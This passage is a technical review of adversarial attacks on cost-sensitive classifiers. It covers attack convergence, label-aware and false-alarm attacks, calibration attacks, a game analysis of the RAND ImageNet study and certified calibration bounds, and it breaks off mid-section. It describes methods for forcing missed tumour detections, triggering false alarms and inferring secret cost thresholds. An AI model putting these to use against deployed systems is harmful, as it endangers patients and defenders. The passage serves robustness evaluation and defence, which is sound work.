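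The number of steps an attack needs depends on the network and the budget. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) attacked a network trained at a budget of 4/255 and measured robust accuracies of 13.85% after 5 steps, 11.44% after 10, 11.07% after 50 and 11.06% after 100, so ten steps were nearly enough in this case. The only way to find the number for another network or budget is to add steps until the result stops changing.

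*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a widely used checklist that requires testers to adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds and verify that each has converged. AutoAttack runs 100 steps by default, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced this to 40 to save computation and acknowledges that some borderline images survive the attack as a result.

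Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack and software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and found that only a few were consistently strong. Some implementations crashed or contained errors, and seemingly minor differences between implementations could greatly change how robust a network appeared.

By these standards, the RAND study adapted two of its three attacks to the costs, but all three used the same search method, and the main results come from runs that had not converged. Its perturbation budget of 16/255 would also be unusually large today. Bunzel lists 30 robust ImageNet models with an average robust accuracy of 46.69%, measured with AutoAttack at 4/255. These accuracies are not comparable with the RAND study's.

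### Using the true label

Because maxi-min doesn't use the true label, it can work against the attacker. Suppose the network already mistakes a malignant tumour for a harmless one and gives the sensitive classes a combined probability of 1%. Maxi-min raises that probability to increase the expected cost of the "harmless" decision. Once the probability exceeds about 2.4%, the minimum-cost rule switches to a sensitive class, so the attack corrects a miss that would have cost 200.

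Maxi-min also tends to stop too early. It pushes a correctly recognised sensitive image towards the border between the two kinds of decision, where the image may still land on the safe side. An attacker who knows the true label would keep pushing. The full problem for such an attacker is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} C\big(y \to \hat{k}(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the decision that the classifier's rule produces. PGD cannot solve this directly, because the decision changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The attacker can instead take the possible decisions in order of their true cost, starting with the worst. For each decision $k$, PGD lowers

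$$\text{cost}(k \mid x+\delta) - \min_{j \ne k} \text{cost}(j \mid x+\delta)$$

and succeeds when this difference becomes negative, because $k$ is then the cheapest decision by the classifier's estimate. With the ImageNet costs there is a shortcut. To cause a miss, the attacker lowers the total probability of the sensitive classes until it is below the threshold of about 2%, and any insensitive class can take up the rest. To cause a false alarm, the attacker raises that total above the threshold.

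Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a similar attack on networks that use the most-probable-class rule. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images whose 100 classes form 20 groups, and counted only errors that put an image in the wrong group. Their attack knows the true label and tries every class outside the correct group in turn until one succeeds. At a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, the share of images that stayed in the correct group was:

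| Training | Ordinary PGD | Attack on every class outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary attacks | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Attacks aimed at other groups | 41.3% | 22.1% |

Ordinary PGD made all three networks look much safer than they were. It pushes an image towards the wrong class that is easiest to reach, which is often a similar one. The classes in CIFAR-10 fall into two groups, animals and vehicles, and about three quarters of the errors PGD caused in an adversarially trained network stayed within the correct group.

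The stronger attack also changed the ranking. Under ordinary PGD, the network trained on attacks aimed at other groups looked better than the one trained on ordinary attacks, but under the stronger attack it looked slightly worse. The second test used only 1,000 images, so a gap of 2.5 percentage points may be partly chance, but the test did not show the advantage seen under ordinary PGD.

### More severe errors are harder to cause

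Jeanneret and colleagues measured the severity of an error by how far apart the true and predicted species are on the tree of life. They attacked networks that distinguish 1,010 species and compared ordinary PGD with attacks that concentrate on distant species. One version attacks a whole branch of the tree, whose probability is the sum of its species' probabilities, much like the shortcut for the ImageNet costs.

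This branch attack produced the most severe errors. On average, its successful attacks landed 0.86 to 1.67 levels farther up the tree than PGD's. It also succeeded less often, because it ignores the easiest targets, the closely related species that an image may resemble. Maxi-min showed the same pattern under the most-probable-class rule, causing fewer but higher-cost errors than the targeted attacks.

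Jeanneret and colleagues also built the branch attack into AutoAttack. Under this version, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 16.65% at a budget of 4/255 and 4.97% at 8/255. The average severity of its errors rose from 4.32 levels to 4.92 between the two budgets.

Two later papers design attacks around costs in other ways. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) generates targeted attacks for pairs of classes that are costly to confuse, and trains on the resulting examples. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) studies models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem, such as choosing the cheapest plan. It compares an ordinary one-step attack, which increases the prediction error, with one that increases regret, the extra cost of the chosen decision over the best one. The regret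 attack needs a smoothed version of the decision because gradient-based attacks such as PGD cannot follow a decision that changes in jumps.

### Attacks that only cause false alarms

An attacker may try to cause false alarms rather than missed detections. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a false-positive attack on an intrusion detector, a program that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Harmless activity triggers the alarm, and an automatic response may then delete important data. A steady stream of false alarms can also degrade the detector's performance.

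The minimum-cost rule makes these attacks easier because it lowers the threshold for an alarm. The RAND results may already include many false alarms. Under the minimum-cost rule, attacks aimed at the costliest targets reduced accuracy from 61.2% to 41.0% but raised the average cost only from 2.38 to 2.98. The average cost per error under attack was therefore about 5, the same as the cost of a false alarm. Other mixtures of errors could produce the same average, and Hartnett and colleagues do not break the errors down by type.

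*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) presents an attack designed only to cause false alarms. It targets websites that screen posts with a text classifier and use a second program, a detector, to check the text for tampering. A human moderator reviews the posts that the detector flags. The attack finds the words that most influence the classifier and inserts words beside them that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct. The moderator then sees a correct label and an alarm for no apparent reason. After enough of these alarms, the company may stop trusting the detector and switch it off.

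The attack lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 20 to 71 percentage points, averaged over the classifiers in each test, depending on the detector and the texts. In one of the worst cases, a detector's accuracy on film reviews fell from 86.5% to 9.1%. The classifiers themselves became slightly more accurate on average, so testing only the classifiers would have revealed nothing wrong. A simple check of the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy without retraining.

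Physical objects can trigger false alarms as well. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) used image generators to create objects that look natural but that object detectors misidentify. The attack worked across different detectors and in a physical test. The attacker makes a new object instead of altering an existing image, so the attack has no perturbation budget, and robustness within a budget doesn't guarantee protection against it.

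Testers have to report false alarms separately to measure such attacks. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a suitable quantity, the probability that an automated defence takes disruptive action on harmless activity that an attacker has altered by no more than a set distance. An average cost can hide this figure. With the ImageNet costs, false alarms on every harmless image would add 4.5 to the average, while misses on every sensitive image would add 20. The matrix also assigns every false alarm the same cost of 5, although the thousandth of the day may do more harm than the first if it delays the response to a real alarm.

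### The attack has to fit the decision rule

AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when some other class has a higher logit than the true class. This test is correct for the most-probable-class rule, but for the minimum-cost rule it can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. In the tumour example, the minimum-cost rule decides "malignant" when the probability of malignancy is above about 9%. If an attack lowers that probability from 90% to 30% for a malignant tumour, AutoAttack counts a success, although the decision is still "malignant". If an attack raises it from 5% to 20% for a benign tumour, AutoAttack counts a failure, although the decision has changed to "malignant".

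*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. It examines defences that add a dummy class for each real one. For instance, the network learns to assign attacked images of a cat to "dummy cat", and the last step turns "dummy cat" back into "cat". An ordinary attack lowers the logit for "cat", so the network assigns the image to "dummy cat" and the final answer is still correct.

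Yu and colleagues therefore built an attack that lowers both logits at once. If $z_y$ is the logit of the true class and $z_{y'}$ that of its dummy, the attack succeeds only when

$$\max(z_y, z_{y'}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y'\}} z_i$$

The new attack gives more weight to whichever of the two logits is higher at each step. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, it reduced the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack.

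Dummy classes and error costs are largely unrelated, but both change how logits become a decision. To attack a minimum-cost classifier, a tester can replace the logits with negative expected costs, so that the highest score belongs to the decision the classifier makes. The attack should then target high-cost errors first, because an attack that accepts any error will often stop at a low-cost one.

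A single attack can miss weaknesses even when it targets the right system. Ma and colleagues also built two-stage classifiers, in which one model picks the group and others pick the class within it. With adversarial training, attacking only the first stage for 20 steps left 29.96% of the images classified in the correct group, while attacking the whole system left 25.8%. Without adversarial training, the first-stage attack was the stronger one, leaving 0% compared with 4%. It is therefore safer to run both attacks and count an image as robust only if it stays in the correct group under both.

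### What the attacker needs to know about the costs

Hartnett and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the cost matrix, but they point out that real attackers often won't. How much this lack of knowledge protects the defender depends on the attack, and with two classes it hardly helps. An attacker who wants a miss lowers the probability of malignant as far as the budget allows, whatever the costs are. The costs determine only how low that probability must go for the attack to succeed.

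With many classes, the attacker needs to know which ones are sensitive. This is obvious in a hospital, but a security agency may keep its list secret. To use Maxi-min, the attacker also needs the exact ratios between the costs, because they determine the position of the border that the attack targets. The RAND matrix has four different costs, so the attacker would have to find three ratios.

Hartnett and colleagues left open whether an attacker could work out the costs by watching the classifier's decisions. With two classes, an attacker who has a copy of the network can do this easily. If the system flags an image with a 3% probability of being in the sensitive class but not one with 2%, the threshold lies between them, and a miss costs between 32 and 49 times as much as a false alarm. Testing an image at 2.5% halves the remaining range of thresholds. The attacker learns almost nothing from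 images far from the threshold, because the system would treat them the same way under most cost ratios.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) formalises this kind of inference, known as inverse decision theory. The observer knows how inputs and correct decisions are distributed, assumes the decision maker minimises expected cost, and works out the relative cost of the two errors from the observed decisions. The paper also covers decision makers who can choose only from a limited set of rules.

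A defender can make the inference harder by adding randomness. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) does this for optimisation problems with hidden costs. The method sometimes replaces the best decision with one that is nearly as good, and it stores its choice so that an attacker cannot average out the randomness by repeating a query. The defender's expected loss grows at most in proportion to the amount of randomness.

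The equivalent in classification would be to randomise decisions close to the threshold, where both options have similar expected costs. If a miss costs 200 and a false alarm costs 5, choosing at random whenever the sensitive probability is between 2% and 3% would add at most 1.15 to the expected cost of any image. This would hide the exact cost ratio, but it would not stop an attacker who pushes a malignant image's sensitive probability as far below the threshold as possible.

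## Does calibrating the probabilities help the defender or the attacker?

The most-probable-class rule depends only on the order of the probabilities. It makes the same decision whether a network gives "benign" 60% or 99%. The minimum-cost rule compares probabilities with a threshold, so their exact values matter. Suppose a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for malignancy at about 9%. If a network gives a group of tumours a 5% probability of malignancy and 12% of them are in fact malignant, the rule classifies them all as benign, although sending them all for tests would have a lower expected cost.

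Calibrating a network means adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Hartnett and colleagues tested whether this protects the minimum-cost rule from attack. They also tested the case where the attacker calibrates the copy of the network used to design the attack.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

A network's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the most probable class. To measure calibration, testers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

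$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 90%, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 65 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the calibration error, their average, is 0.075. The network is overconfident on the first 100 and underconfident on the second, but the calibration error ignores the direction of the gaps.

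The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence by bringing the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence by moving them apart. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest calibration error on a separate set of images.

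Temperature scaling never changes the order of the probabilities, so the most probable class stays the same, but the minimum-cost decision can change. Suppose a network gives a tumour image a logit of 2.5 for benign and 0 for malignant, which makes the probability of malignancy 7.6%. If missing a malignant tumour costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost is 0.76 for "benign" and 0.92 for "malignant", so the minimum-cost decision is "benign". At a temperature of 1.25, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability of malignancy rises to 12%. The expected costs are then 1.19 and 0.88, so the decision changes to "malignant".

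With two classes, changing the temperature has the same effect as changing the cost ratio. Scaling divides the log-odds by $T$, so the rule decides "malignant" when the original log-odds exceed $T \ln(c_f/c_m)$. At a temperature of 1.25, a cost ratio of 10 works like a ratio of $10^{1.25}$, or about 18. Calibration therefore makes the rule more cautious if the network was overconfident and less cautious if it was underconfident.

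A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the rule receives accurate probabilities. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that the usual measure of calibration error ignores every class except the most probable one. In the ImageNet experiment, the decision depends on whether the 100 sensitive classes have a combined probability above about 2%. A network could report 1% when the correct figure is 3% and still have a very low calibration error.

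### Calibration in the ImageNet experiment

Hartnett and colleagues calibrated ResNeXt-101 on 5,000 unaltered images and tested it on the other 45,000. Its calibration error before calibration was 0.055, which they considered fairly good. A temperature of 1.124 reduced the error to 0.016, which indicates that the network had been slightly overconfident.

Even this mild temperature can change decisions when there are a thousand classes. Suppose the network gives 89% to one harmless class and spreads the other 11% evenly over the remaining 999. The sensitive classes have a combined probability of 1.1%, below the threshold of 2.4%. After scaling, the harmless class has 75% and the sensitive classes together have 2.5%, which is above the threshold, so the classifier chooses a sensitive class instead.

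On unaltered images, calibration reduced the accuracy of the minimum-cost rule from 61.2% to 57.5%, while the average cost fell only from 2.38 to 2.35, well within the margin of error.

Calibration mattered more under attack. The maxi-min attack, which raises the expected cost of the classifier's cheapest decision, gave these results against the minimum-cost rule:

| Who calibrates | Accuracy | Average cost | Sensitive images missed (estimate) |
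|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.2% | 3.50 ± 0.16 | 8% |
| Defender only | 37.6% | 3.38 ± 0.10 | 3% |
| Attacker only | 55.0% | 4.16 ± 0.21 | 13% |
| Both | 46.2% | 3.39 ± 0.14 | 6% |

We can estimate the number of misses, which Hartnett and colleagues do not report, from their confidence intervals. A miss costs 200 and every other error costs at most 5, so misses cause nearly all the variation in cost. An interval of ±0.21 over 45,000 images implies a variance of about 517. Each miss contributes about 200², or 40,000, so about 1.3% of all images were misses, or 13% of the sensitive ones.

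These figures make sense because maxi-min pushes an image towards the border between decisions, and the attacker's temperature determines where that border appears to be. In a two-class version with costs of 5 and 200, an uncalibrated attacker aims for a probability of 2.4% for the sensitive class. A calibrated attacker aims for 2.4% after scaling, which is 1.6% before scaling.

If only the attacker calibrates, the attack pushes sensitive images down towards 1.6%, while the defender's threshold is still 2.4%. Sensitive images that fall below it become misses. Harmless images that the attack pushes up to 1.6% stay below the threshold and cause no false alarms, which explains the high accuracy of 55.0%. If only the defender calibrates, the attack aims for 2.4%, while the defender's threshold on the same scale is 1.6%. Sensitive images then stay above the threshold, and many harmless ones rise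 above it and become false alarms.

Calibrating the defender had the opposite effect against attacks that push an image towards a particular wrong class. With the most costly targets and an uncalibrated attacker, it reduced accuracy from 41.0% to 33.7% and raised the average cost from 2.98 to 3.25. The intervals imply that these attacks caused a miss on only 1% to 2% of sensitive images, so most of the damage came from false alarms, which calibration made easier to cause. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that whether a defender should calibrate depends on the attack.

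Calibration may help against maxi-min because it acts like a higher cost for misses, rather than because it makes the probabilities more accurate. With two classes, a temperature of 1.124 has the same effect as raising the cost ratio from 40 to about 63. An uncalibrated defender who entered a higher cost for misses might have done just as well, but Hartnett and colleagues did not test this.

### The choice as a game

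Hartnett and colleagues combined the results in a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The defender chooses one of the two decision rules and whether to calibrate, which gives four defences. The attacker chooses one of three attacks and whether to calibrate, which gives six. The pay-off to the attacker is the defender's average cost:

| Defence | Random target | Random target, calibrated | Costliest target | Costliest target, calibrated | Maxi-min | Maxi-min, calibrated |
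|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Most probable class, calibrated | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Minimum cost | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Minimum cost, calibrated | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.38 | 3.39 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In this table, it is a pay-off that is the highest in its row, which compares the attacker's options, and the lowest in its column, which compares the defender's. The only such pay-off is 3.39, where both sides calibrate, the defender uses the minimum-cost rule and the attacker uses maxi-min. Calibrated maxi-min has the highest pay-off in every row, so it is the attacker's best choice whatever the defender does. No single choice is best for the defender against every attack, because the uncalibrated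 minimum-cost rule does better than the calibrated one against targeted attacks.

The equilibrium is correct for these average costs, but some of the differences between them are too small to rely on. Against a calibrated minimum-cost defender, the average cost was 3.39 ± 0.14 for calibrated maxi-min, 3.38 ± 0.10 for uncalibrated maxi-min and 3.25 ± 0.06 for the costliest targets. All three intervals overlap, so the attacker's best reply is uncertain. The defender's best reply to calibrated maxi-min is much clearer, because calibrated minimum-cost defence has an average cost of 3.39 ± 0.14, well below the alternative's 4.16 ± 0.21.

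More attack steps could also change the attacker's best reply. All the numbers in the table come from ten-step attacks. In the longer runs, which used no calibration, maxi-min lost much of its advantage against the minimum-cost rule. If more steps raised the cost of the costliest-target attack against a calibrated defender from 3.25 to 3.45 and changed nothing else, the attacker would prefer that attack to maxi-min whenever the defender calibrated. The defender would then stop calibrating, and the attacker would return to maxi-min. No pair of choices would be stable, so both sides would have to choose at random with fixed probabilities. In this example, the defender would calibrate about 95% of the time, and the attacker would use maxi-min about 37% of the time.

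The advice to the defender would therefore barely change. A defender who has to choose first, as most do, can compare the worst result in each row, which is 4.16 without calibration and 3.39 with it. But the game leaves out attackers who know the true label and push an image as far past the border as they can. These attackers don't need to know exactly where the border is, so they would gain much less from matching the defender's temperature.

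Temperature can also matter to an attacker because when a network is almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and PGD has little to follow. The network then appears robust only because its probabilities are extreme. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers could remove much of this apparent robustness in overconfident models by calibrating them before the attack. For underconfident models, they had to search for a suitable temperature. AutoAttack avoids part of the problem because one of its PGD attacks uses a loss that stays the same when all logits are rescaled, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains.

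### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also target the calibration itself. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that change a network's confidence without changing its most probable class, $\hat{y}$. An underconfidence attack reduces the lead of that class over the runner-up, and an overconfidence attack raises its probability towards 1:

$$\min_\delta \Big[p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne \hat{y}} p(j \mid x+\delta)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\delta \Big[1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

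The search discards any change that would alter the predicted label. A maximum miscalibration attack makes the network underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong. A random confidence attack gives each image an arbitrary target confidence.

The maximum miscalibration attack can raise the calibration error of a network with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$ to at most $1 - q/K$. In that worst case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every correct one has a confidence of only $1/K$, so the average gap is $(1-q) + q(1 - 1/K)$. For a network with 100 classes and an accuracy of 88%, the limit is 0.99.

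Obadinma and colleagues ran most of these attacks without access to the network's weights, by submitting altered images and watching the probabilities. For a standard image network, ResNet-50, the calibration error was:

| Images | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
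| German traffic signs | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |

The maximum miscalibration attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image on CIFAR-100 and 102 on the traffic signs. Overconfidence attacks had little effect on the calibration error because these networks were usually right and already confident. Reducing confidence also took fewer queries than increasing it. For CIFAR-100 images with about 90% confidence, an attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by ten.

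In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a network still recognised a picture of a Samoyed dog after such an attack, but with a confidence of only 2.3%. According to *The Confidence Trap* (2026), this kind of attack is harder to design for networks that process graphs, because even a tiny change to a graph often changes the label.

Programs that look for tampering have more trouble with these attacks than with ordinary ones. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues on CIFAR-100, one detector scored 90.1 against an ordinary black-box attack but 54.2 against the underconfidence version, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Another detector fell only from 99.8 to 90.2, so detection is still possible.

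### When the label stays but the decision changes

An attack can change a minimum-cost decision without changing the predicted label. Suppose a network gives a malignant tumour a 15% probability of malignancy. The most probable class is "benign", but the minimum-cost rule, with a threshold of 9%, correctly decides "malignant". An overconfidence attack that raises the probability of "benign" from 85% to 95% lowers the probability of malignancy to 5%, so the rule decides "benign" and the cancer is missed. Similarly, an attack that lowers the probability of "benign" from 97% to 80% for a harmless tumour causes a false alarm.

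With two classes, these attacks cannot cause a miss if "malignant" is already the most probable class, because its probability stays above 50%. The patients at risk are the malignant cases that the minimum-cost rule catches even though "benign" is more probable. In the ImageNet experiment, the minimum-cost rule cut the share of sensitive images that ResNeXt-101 missed from at least 25% to at most 10%, so at least 15% of the sensitive images were vulnerable because only that rule caught them.

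Developers who monitor only the accuracy of the most probable class would not notice the attack. Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses predicted default risks to price loans. If an attacker distorts those risks, the lender may underprice bad loans or lose good customers to competitors. A lender that monitors calibration is still vulnerable, because an attacker could distort the calibration just to make the lender take the system offline.

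Adversarial training limits how much an attacker can change the confidence. Emde and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, keeping the labels fixed. They measured the calibration error in bins with equal numbers of predictions:

| Training | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Probability of true class lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
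| Ordinary | 3.70% | 25.17% | 23.72% | 47.23% |
| Adversarial | 9.03% | 13.54% | 0.91% | 11.62% |

The adversarially trained network started with a higher calibration error but was much more stable under attack. Obadinma and colleagues found the same pattern in three robust CIFAR-100 networks. A maximum miscalibration attack raised their calibration errors from between 0.137 and 0.190 to between 0.209 and 0.248.

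Temperature scaling does not protect calibration from attack. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had a calibration error of 0.034 before the attack and 0.643 after it. With adversarial training, the error after the attack was 0.431, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88% to 79%. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, had one of the lowest errors after the attack, 0.218. It raises low confidences into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate network is rarely unsure unless someone has attacked it.

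Compression scaling could be dangerous when combined with the minimum-cost rule, which depends on the probability given to the less likely class. If the scaling raised the probability of "benign" from 60% to 95%, the probability of "malignant" would fall from 40% to 5%, and the decision would change from "malignant" to "benign". Obadinma and colleagues judged defences by calibration error, so their tests would not reveal this problem.

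### Guarantees on calibration

Emde and colleagues tried to limit how much damage any attack within a budget can do to calibration. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. For each image, this method certifies that the label cannot change and gives a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ on the confidence. These limits hold with high probability.

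They first bounded the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the worst case, the attacker pushes the confidence of each correct prediction down to its lower limit and that of each wrong prediction up to its upper limit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} u_i^2\right]$$

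A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.9 normally contributes 0.01 to the sum. If the lower limit on that confidence is 0.7, the prediction contributes 0.09 in the worst case.

The calibration error is harder to bound because it averages within bins, where an overconfident mistake can cancel out an underconfident correct answer. An attacker can increase the error by moving the two into different bins. Finding the worst case therefore requires assigning every image to a bin and choosing its confidence at the same time, which Emde and colleagues formulated as a mixed-integer program. Their solver finds only an approximate maximum, so the true worst case may be higher, and they call the result an approximate certificate.

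For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the approximate worst-case calibration error was 49.30%. Training on examples that attack calibration reduced it to 41.32%. At a budget of 0.05, the same training reduced it only from 10.90% to 9.97%, and on ImageNet it made almost no difference. Even after this training, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be up to 41 percentage points, which is far too large for decisions that depend on a threshold of 2% or 9%.

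The limits for individual images can be more useful to a minimum-cost classifier. If an image is certified to stay classified as "benign" with at least 93% confidence, its probability of malignancy is at most 7%. With a threshold of 9%, no attack within the budget can then change the decision.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound for medical image classifiers that needs no retraining or smoothing. For each bin, it adds three terms:

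$$\text{gap under attack} \le \text{measured gap} + \text{sampling error} + L\,R$$

Here $R$ is the attacker's ℓ2 budget and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the confidence of any image in the bin changes with the input. In tests on eight medical datasets similar to those used for calibration, with two sizes of network, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins. The gap measured on attacked images, used directly as the bound, held for 34% to 48% of bins. This comparison favours the new method because a measured gap has no safety margin.

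The bound is not guaranteed to hold, however, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the gradient at the original image, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere within the budget. Their sampling term covers chance variation between sets of images but not labels that an attacker changes. The bounds were also loose, differing from the actual gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average in those tests. Fillioux and colleagues describe the method as an exploratory first step.

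### Are robust networks too confident or not confident enough?

Calibration makes the minimum-cost rule more cautious only if the network was overconfident. ResNeXt-101 was slightly overconfident, but many robust networks are not. *RobustBench* reports that most CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were clearly underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. Their calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, and one reached 70%. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

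In the ImageNet results by Emde and colleagues, raising the confidence of an adversarially trained network cut its calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%, so this network was also underconfident overall.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks with ordinary versions of the same designs. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, measured by their average confidence in wrong predictions. This is compatible with the findings of *RobustBench*, because a network with low confidence in all its predictions will have less confidence in its mistakes and too little in its correct answers. They also report average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 of 0.19 for robust networks and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 4% in *RobustBench*, and an accurate network cannot be overconfident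 by 67 points on average, so the two papers probably calculate calibration error differently.

The results of the RAND game might therefore reverse for an underconfident network. At a temperature of 0.8, the two-class threshold of 2.4% would correspond to about 5% on the uncalibrated scale. A calibrated defender would raise fewer false alarms but miss more sensitive images, including some that maxi-min had pushed only as far as 2.4%. Before applying the advice to calibrate to another network, a defender should measure whether that network is overconfident or underconfident and repeat the attacks on it.

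### Unaltered or attacked images?

Hartnett and colleagues chose their temperature using unaltered images, but a network can be underconfident on those and overconfident under attack. *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that adversarial training made networks less overconfident on unaltered images, but that their calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly as training continued. A temperature below 1 might correct underconfidence on unaltered images but worsen overconfidence on attacked ones.

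A single temperature cannot suit every image. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that ordinary networks tend to be overconfident about the images that are easiest to attack and well calibrated on the hardest, although the pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Temperature scaling also left much of the calibration error on images with noise, blur and similar damage. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), it reduced that error for adversarially trained networks from 10.8% to 6.7% with ℓ∞ training and from 10.5% to 5.8% with ℓ2 training.

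Calibration on attacked images depends on the attack used to make them. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) uses attacked examples to set the score that an image must exceed to pass as real rather than AI-generated. This threshold is stricter than one based on unaltered images, and the defender has to repeat the procedure for a different attack. The method changes the threshold and not the scores, but a temperature chosen on attacked images would have the same limitation.

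The right probability also depends on how often attacks occur. If one image in a thousand is attacked, a temperature that suits attacked images will distort the probabilities of the other 999. A defender could instead measure the average cost at several temperatures, on unaltered images and under several attacks, weight the results by how likely each attack is, and choose the temperature with the lowest cost. Calibration error does not account for the difference in harm between misjudging a dog breed and misjudging a tumour.

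## Can error costs be built into robust training?

Calibration and the minimum-cost rule leave a network's weights unchanged, so they can move protection from one class to another but cannot add any. Retraining might add some, because a network has limited capacity and uniform robust training uses it to resist every possible error. A developer who cares about only some errors could use that capacity to resist those. Zhang and Evans built this idea into training with certificates. Other methods, which don't use certificates, add the costs to ordinary adversarial training or use attacks to make extra training images.

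### A bound on the network's output

Zhang and Evans started from Wong and Kolter's 2018 method. To certify an image of class $y$ against a wrong class $k$, the method computes $J(y \to k)$, a lower bound on the logit of $y$ minus the logit of $k$.

Such a bound is hard to compute because of the network's neurons. Each one forms a weighted sum $\hat{z}$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(\hat{z}, 0)$, a function called ReLU. As the attacker varies the image within the budget, $\hat{z}$ varies between a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$. If both limits are positive, the neuron outputs $\hat{z}$, and if both are negative, it outputs 0. If $\ell$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the output follows a line with a bend at zero. Each such neuron can be on either side of its bend, and a network with thousands of them has too many combinations to check.

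The method replaces each bent line with the triangle around it:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat{z} - \ell)}{u - \ell}$$

Suppose $\hat{z}$ can vary between −1 and 3. When $\hat{z}$ is 0, the real neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75. The triangles make the bound looser, but they turn the search for the smallest difference between two logits into a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

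Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would still make training too slow. But any valid solution of a linear program's dual gives a lower bound on the original's minimum. Wong and Kolter found a dual solution that a second network with the same number of layers can compute in one pass. This network outputs $J(y \to k)$, and if the value is positive, the image is certified against the error $y \to k$. Since $J$ depends on the classifier's weights, training can raise it by gradient descent.

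### The cost-weighted loss

Wong and Kolter raised the bound for all wrong classes alike. Zhang and Evans weighted each wrong class by its cost:

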